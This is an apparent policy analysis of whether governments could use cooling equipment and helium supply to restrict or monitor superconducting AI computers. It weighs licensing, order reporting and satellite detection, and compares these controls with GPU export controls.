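Japan and the United States could together restrict most of the small coolers made outside China. To do so, they would have to extend their controls to Gifford-McMahon and hybrid coolers, which the 2024 US rule leaves out. Other governments might follow, since the United States offers easier licensing to countries that adopt matching controls (Fortune, 2024). But a 10-watt machine needs only about five of the coolers that hospitals buy by the thousand. To keep five away from one company, governments would have to track new and used coolers and spare parts around the world.

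Only China could do much to limit superconducting computing by restricting regenerator materials, and it already has the licensing system to do so. It could require cooler makers to promise that no beads of these materials would end up in a superconducting computer. It would have little way of checking, because the beads sit inside sealed cold heads that may change hands several times. Refusing to supply a cooler maker at all would put pressure on that company, but it would also threaten the supply of coolers for hospitals.

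France and Switzerland matter most for large plants because Air Liquide builds them in France and Linde builds them in Switzerland. A small coalition that included both countries could cover nearly all the plants made outside China. An EU rule alone would not cover Linde's factory, because Switzerland is not in the European Union. Germany, Japan and Britain could also restrict helium compressors, but makers of ordinary industrial compressors could probably supply substitutes for those more easily than for the turbines.

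Helium supply is easier to restrict through the gas companies than at the gas fields. A handful of companies, including Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products, own containers, run storage sites and hold long-term contracts with producers. This concentration makes helium easier to control than oil. A government could order these companies not to supply a particular data center, and they would probably obey.

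The order would be much harder to enforce on the companies' customers. Helium from a party-balloon dealer is as good as any other once a purifier has removed the air. The 2 tonnes of helium in a compact 10-kilowatt machine, about as much as 16 traditional MRI scanners hold, would fill less than half of a shipping container.

Cutting off the buyer's whole country would also let some helium through. A country that uses 1% of the world's helium needs about 320 tonnes a year. If suppliers stopped 95% of that, the remaining 16 tonnes would still fill eight compact machines. The government could give the computers priority, leaving hospitals and factories to bear the shortage.

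In 1938 the United States refused to sell Germany helium for its passenger airships, and Germany had to use flammable hydrogen instead. The United States was then practically the only producer, and one large airship needed about 200,000 cubic meters of helium, enough to fill 16 compact 10-kilowatt computers. The owner of such a computer today has more suppliers and needs far less gas.

### Refusing a new machine and squeezing a running one

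A government can most easily stop a superconducting computer before its owner receives the refrigeration plant. Without the plant, the owner cannot run the chips as a full-size computer. A Chinese replacement might take a year or two to arrive, and an owner that had to develop its own turbines could need three to five years.

Refusing the first fill of helium would also delay a new machine, but probably not for long, because the buyer could collect gas in small lots while engineers built the rest of the machine. A refusal would cause the most delay if it came unexpectedly, after the plant was finished but before the buyer had stored any helium.

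Once the machine is running, its supplies give an outside government much less power:

| What suppliers withhold | When the owner first feels it | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Service for small coolers | after about 14 months, usually as a gradual loss of cooling | store spare cold heads or hire an independent firm |
| Turbines for a plant | at the next failure, on average every 20 months to 4 years | keep a spare of each model |
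| Compressor overhauls | about every four and a half years | hire another compressor company |
| Make-up helium | after about two years with a 1.5-tonne reserve | add more tanks and repair leaks |

The turbine intervals assume four to ten turbines and Air Liquide's advertised failure rate. Without a spare, a failed turbine could sharply reduce the plant's cooling, so turbines are probably the owner's greatest vulnerability after helium.

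For helium, the time before a cutoff stops the machine depends on the reserve and the rate of loss:

years of operation = reserve ÷ yearly loss

A system that loses 750 kilograms of helium a year would need a 7.5-tonne reserve to run for ten years. Even at the October 2026 price of $43 per cubic meter, the helium would cost about $1.9 million. Storing it as gas would take about ten of CERN's largest tanks. The refrigeration plant costs around 15 million francs, so an owner that feared a cutoff would have good reason to pay for the extra storage.

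A helium cutoff could still help slow a very large fleet, since a thousand machines might together lose 750 tonnes a year. But those losses would build up slowly, and the owners could shut down some machines and use their helium to refill the rest.

A government could instead try to build a lock into the equipment. Ansari reviews designs for AI chips that would stop working unless someone renewed their license. He cites one estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms fully and another 4 years to get them into enough machines. A lock on a refrigeration plant would be easier to design but easier to remove, because plants run on ordinary industrial controllers that the owner's engineers can replace.

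Controls on coolers or helium would be useful mainly against machines in other countries. A government could license a computer on its own territory directly, or have its electricity cut off, which would stop it within seconds.

### The case for treating cooling as a chokepoint

A supporter of controls would focus on machines with cold loads of 1 kilowatt or more. Such a machine needs a refrigeration plant, and the two established builders outside China make large plants to order. They therefore know who the customer is years before the machine runs, and a government would not have to trace plants sold from stock through middlemen.

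A delay of even a year or two could help a government trying to stay ahead. War on the Rocks notes that quantum-computer builders redesign their hardware every 12 to 18 months, so lead times of six to nine months for cooling equipment already hold them back. If developers of superconducting logic worked at a similar pace, a two-year wait for a plant would set them back at least one generation of hardware.

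Controls could also begin before there are any large superconducting computers to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping known facilities within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden chips that already exist. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the necessary computing power shrinks. About 20.2 million advanced AI chips already exist, but nobody has built a data-center-scale superconducting computer, so governments that tracked every plant from now on would have no old machines to look for.

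Buyers who used small coolers instead would also attract attention. Enough Gifford-McMahon coolers for a 10-kilowatt machine would draw 37.5 megawatts, far above the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find a data center. Refusing to sell a buyer a plant could therefore make an otherwise easily hidden machine hard to hide.

A licensing rule for coolers that remove at least 500 watts of heat would place little burden on other users. MRI coolers remove one or two watts, so hospitals would not need licenses for them. The rule would affect physics laboratories, fusion projects and a few companies. Governments could adapt the definition in the existing export rule for helium refrigerators that serve tritium plants.

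Helium could strengthen the refusal, because Linde and Air Liquide sell it as well as plants. A buyer that built its own plant might have to buy helium for it from the same companies. During a shortage, they could supply the new customer last without admitting that anyone had told them to. Verdict quotes an analyst who expects Algeria, Canada and Poland to need substantial investment before they could make up for lost Qatari helium, so the customer would have few new producers to turn to.

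I would take this argument seriously for a private company, or for a country with no cryogenic industry and poor relations with China. The argument depends heavily on the first plant arriving late, because most of the leverage disappears after delivery.

### The case against

China is the obvious target of such controls and also the country best able to get around them. Chinese companies already make small coolers and large plants. China also produces about 500 tonnes of helium a year, enough to fill 250 compact 10-kilowatt machines, and it buys more from Russia. If China were willing to export plants, controls elsewhere would not stop other buyers either.

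According to the website PostQuantum, three European companies held about 70% of the world market for dilution refrigerators, but China depended on them for a much shorter time than supporters of export controls had expected.

Whether a supplier's dominance can be used to limit buyers depends on the reason for it as much as on market share. Linde and Air Liquide dominate the market for helium plants because it is too small to support many companies. If they refused to sell, a competitor would gain the customers it had lacked. A bank cannot easily leave SWIFT because the banks it deals with all use it, but a helium plant works just as well if nobody else owns one from the same builder.

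Farrell and Newman give two examples of countries responding in this way. Before the First World War, Britain dominated undersea telegraph cables, so Germany worked on wireless technology to avoid them. In 2018, the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from American suppliers, which apparently led China's government to rethink its dependence on foreign chips. Chip production is much harder to copy than refrigerator production, so a government should expect an even faster response to controls on cooling.

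Broad controls would do a lot of harm elsewhere because hospitals and chip factories use the same inputs. Verdict points out that quantum processors are made in the same kind of factory as ordinary chips, and imec's circuits would be too. A helium embargo strict enough to stop a superconducting computer would therefore harm the target country's hospitals and its entire chip industry first. A government willing to do that would probably be in a much larger conflict and have more direct ways to stop the computer.

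The circuits may also become easier to cool. In Terada and colleagues' tests, one small cooler removed about 15 times as much heat at 10 K as at 4.2 K. A nitride circuit that ran at 6.4 K might need only a quarter as many coolers as one at 4.2 K, and those coolers could be too weak to fall under the US rule. They could also work without gadolinium, and the new iron-based regenerator material should work better at that temperature.

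Magnesium diboride, another superconductor, has a critical temperature of 39 K. At the same ratio of operating to critical temperature, its circuits could run at about 18 K, where hydrogen is still liquid. Laboratories have made only simple circuits from magnesium diboride, so it will not help anyone build a large machine soon. But controls on coolers or helium would give developers another reason to work on it.

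A buyer who wants computing power can use conventional chips, which do the same work with more electricity. Denying that buyer cooling equipment would matter only if superconducting machines turned out much cheaper or faster, or if the buyer could not get enough GPUs.

I find the case against restricting supply stronger than the case for it when the restrictions cover helium or small coolers, or when they target China. Whether restricting sales of large cooling plants to other countries would work depends mostly on whether China would supply them instead.

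### Monitoring instead of refusing

Governments could use orders placed with builders of refrigeration plants to learn who is building a superconducting computer, without trying to stop the project. Farrell and Newman found that the United States used its position in the internet to gather information even though it lacked the laws to cut other countries off. A buyer who only had to fill out a form would have less reason to look for another supplier than one who was refused a plant.

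A 10-kilowatt machine would leave several signs, but most of them have common look-alikes:

| Sign | What a 10-kilowatt machine would show | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Plant order | one large plant, years before the machine runs | accelerators, fusion projects, quantum computers |
| Electricity use | a steady load of about 3 to 5 megawatts | data centers, factories, hospital campuses |
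| Compressor hall | large compressors, cooling equipment and gas tanks | gas processing, industrial refrigeration, physics laboratories |
| Helium deliveries | 2 to 9 tonnes at first, then less than a tonne a year | gas dealers, chip factories, research institutes |

Plant orders are by far the best sign of superconducting digital computing. Of the 14 plants at CERN, ITER, SLAC and Brisbane, customers ordered 13 for physics or fusion research and one for a quantum computer. Treating every order as suspicious would so far have raised only false alarms. But with one or two large orders a year, inspectors could visit every site. They would easily recognize an accelerator by its kilometers of magnets. A light-based quantum computer would be harder to distinguish from a superconducting digital computer because both have racks of cold chips, so inspectors might need to examine a chip.

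France and Switzerland could require their plant builders to report each order above 1 kilowatt, with the customer's name and purpose. The list would be longer at that size, but probably still short enough to check. It would omit plants made in China unless China joined. A customer could also buy a plant for a laboratory and later connect a computer to it, so inspectors would have to return.

The cooling plant's capacity limits how much heat the computer can produce, but knowing that limit would give the computer's speed only to within a factor of about 20. Operating data might help to identify what the plant is cooling. A computer's heat output rises and falls with its calculations, while that of an accelerator, for example, follows its schedule of runs and shutdowns. An owner could hide the difference by using electric heaters to keep the heat load constant.

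Electricity use is a much weaker sign of superconducting computing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The number between 3 and 5 megawatts is unknown but probably in the hundreds or more. Cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and factories that run around the clock also have steady loads. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates even for detecting conventional AI training from power use, so nobody knows how well the method would work for superconducting computers.

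Satellite monitoring has a similar problem. A 10-megawatt GPU data center needs a row of cooling towers, which looks odd beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite-image classifier that found every data center above that power in its sample and missed all four below it. Under imec's power budget, a 10-kilowatt superconducting machine would use about 5 megawatts, yet it might match the peak speed of 200,000 H100s, which would draw about 200 megawatts.

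If imec's figures are right, superconducting computers would make satellite searches for hidden AI data centers far less useful. Even if the machine were only as fast as 10,000 H100s, the pessimistic estimate, it would use half as much power as those GPUs and be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

Its outdoor equipment would be visible but not very distinctive. Two tonnes of helium stored as gas would fill three of CERN's largest tanks, which look much like propane tanks from above. The compressors and cold box would be indoors. An analyst who already suspected a site could use these details as supporting evidence, but would have trouble finding the site from them alone.

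Tracking helium deliveries would be even less useful for finding a single machine. The first fill could arrive in one or two containers, which a gas dealer might order in a normal week. Later purchases would look like those of a research center such as the Institut Laue-Langevin, which loses nearly as much helium a year as a 10-kilowatt computer would. For small coolers, hospital purchases would be the hardest to tell apart from those for a computer, because hospitals buy so many.

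### Comparison with advanced GPUs

Advanced GPUs are a better chokepoint than any of the cooling inputs, mainly because several steps in their production are very hard to copy. The comparison below uses large plants because they are the strongest candidate among those inputs.

| | Advanced GPUs | Large refrigeration plants |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | one dominant designer, one main manufacturer, one maker of the key machines | two builders outside China |
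| Time to replace | many years, perhaps decades | one to five years |
| Excluding a buyer | possible, but smuggling is common | easy outside China |
| Detectability | most chips traceable to an owner, large clusters visible from space | visible when ordered, harder to find later |
| Lasting effect | strong, because buyers keep needing newer chips | weak after delivery |
| Harm to others | low if controls cover only data-center chips | low |
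| Measuring computing power | straightforward from the number and type of chips | uncertain by a factor of about 20 |

Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-center GPU design above 90%. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. By contrast, a laboratory in Michigan designed and built its own helium plant.

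Controls on GPUs also affect fewer unrelated users than controls on small coolers or helium would. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Rules can single out these chips by performance, but no technical feature distinguishes a 4 K cooler for a computer from one for a hospital.

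Large plants are harder to smuggle than GPUs, though. A GPU fits in a suitcase, while the cold box of an LHC plant weighs 60 tonnes and needs a team of specialists to install. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the rest is traceable too, but that about a million chips could remain unaccounted for. Refrigeration plants of 10 kilowatts could not go missing in such numbers.

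Experience with GPU export controls is discouraging for anyone who hopes to control coolers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes enforcement as leaky and undermined by smuggling. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) judges that the US controls worked reasonably well but warns that further restrictions would increase the incentive to develop an alternative computing industry.

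Relaxing the controls may not remove that incentive. The United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in the hope of keeping Chinese companies on American chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that the sales did not appear to change China's push to make its own chips. The same is likely with cooling equipment, where the domestic alternatives are already closer to the foreign products than they are in chips.

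A refrigeration plant can run for decades and cool several generations of chips, so one successful purchase could support many years of progress in superconducting computing. By contrast, a company that cannot buy new GPUs falls further behind with each generation, even if it keeps all its old ones.

Superconducting chips would be a better target for restrictions than their coolers. Hospitals do not use the chips, owners would need new ones to keep up, and inspectors could estimate a machine's speed from the number and type of chips in it. Existing export rules cover almost any superconducting logic circuit. China also has its own research program for these chips, but its laboratories would have to make processors with billions of junctions, which is much harder than cooling them.
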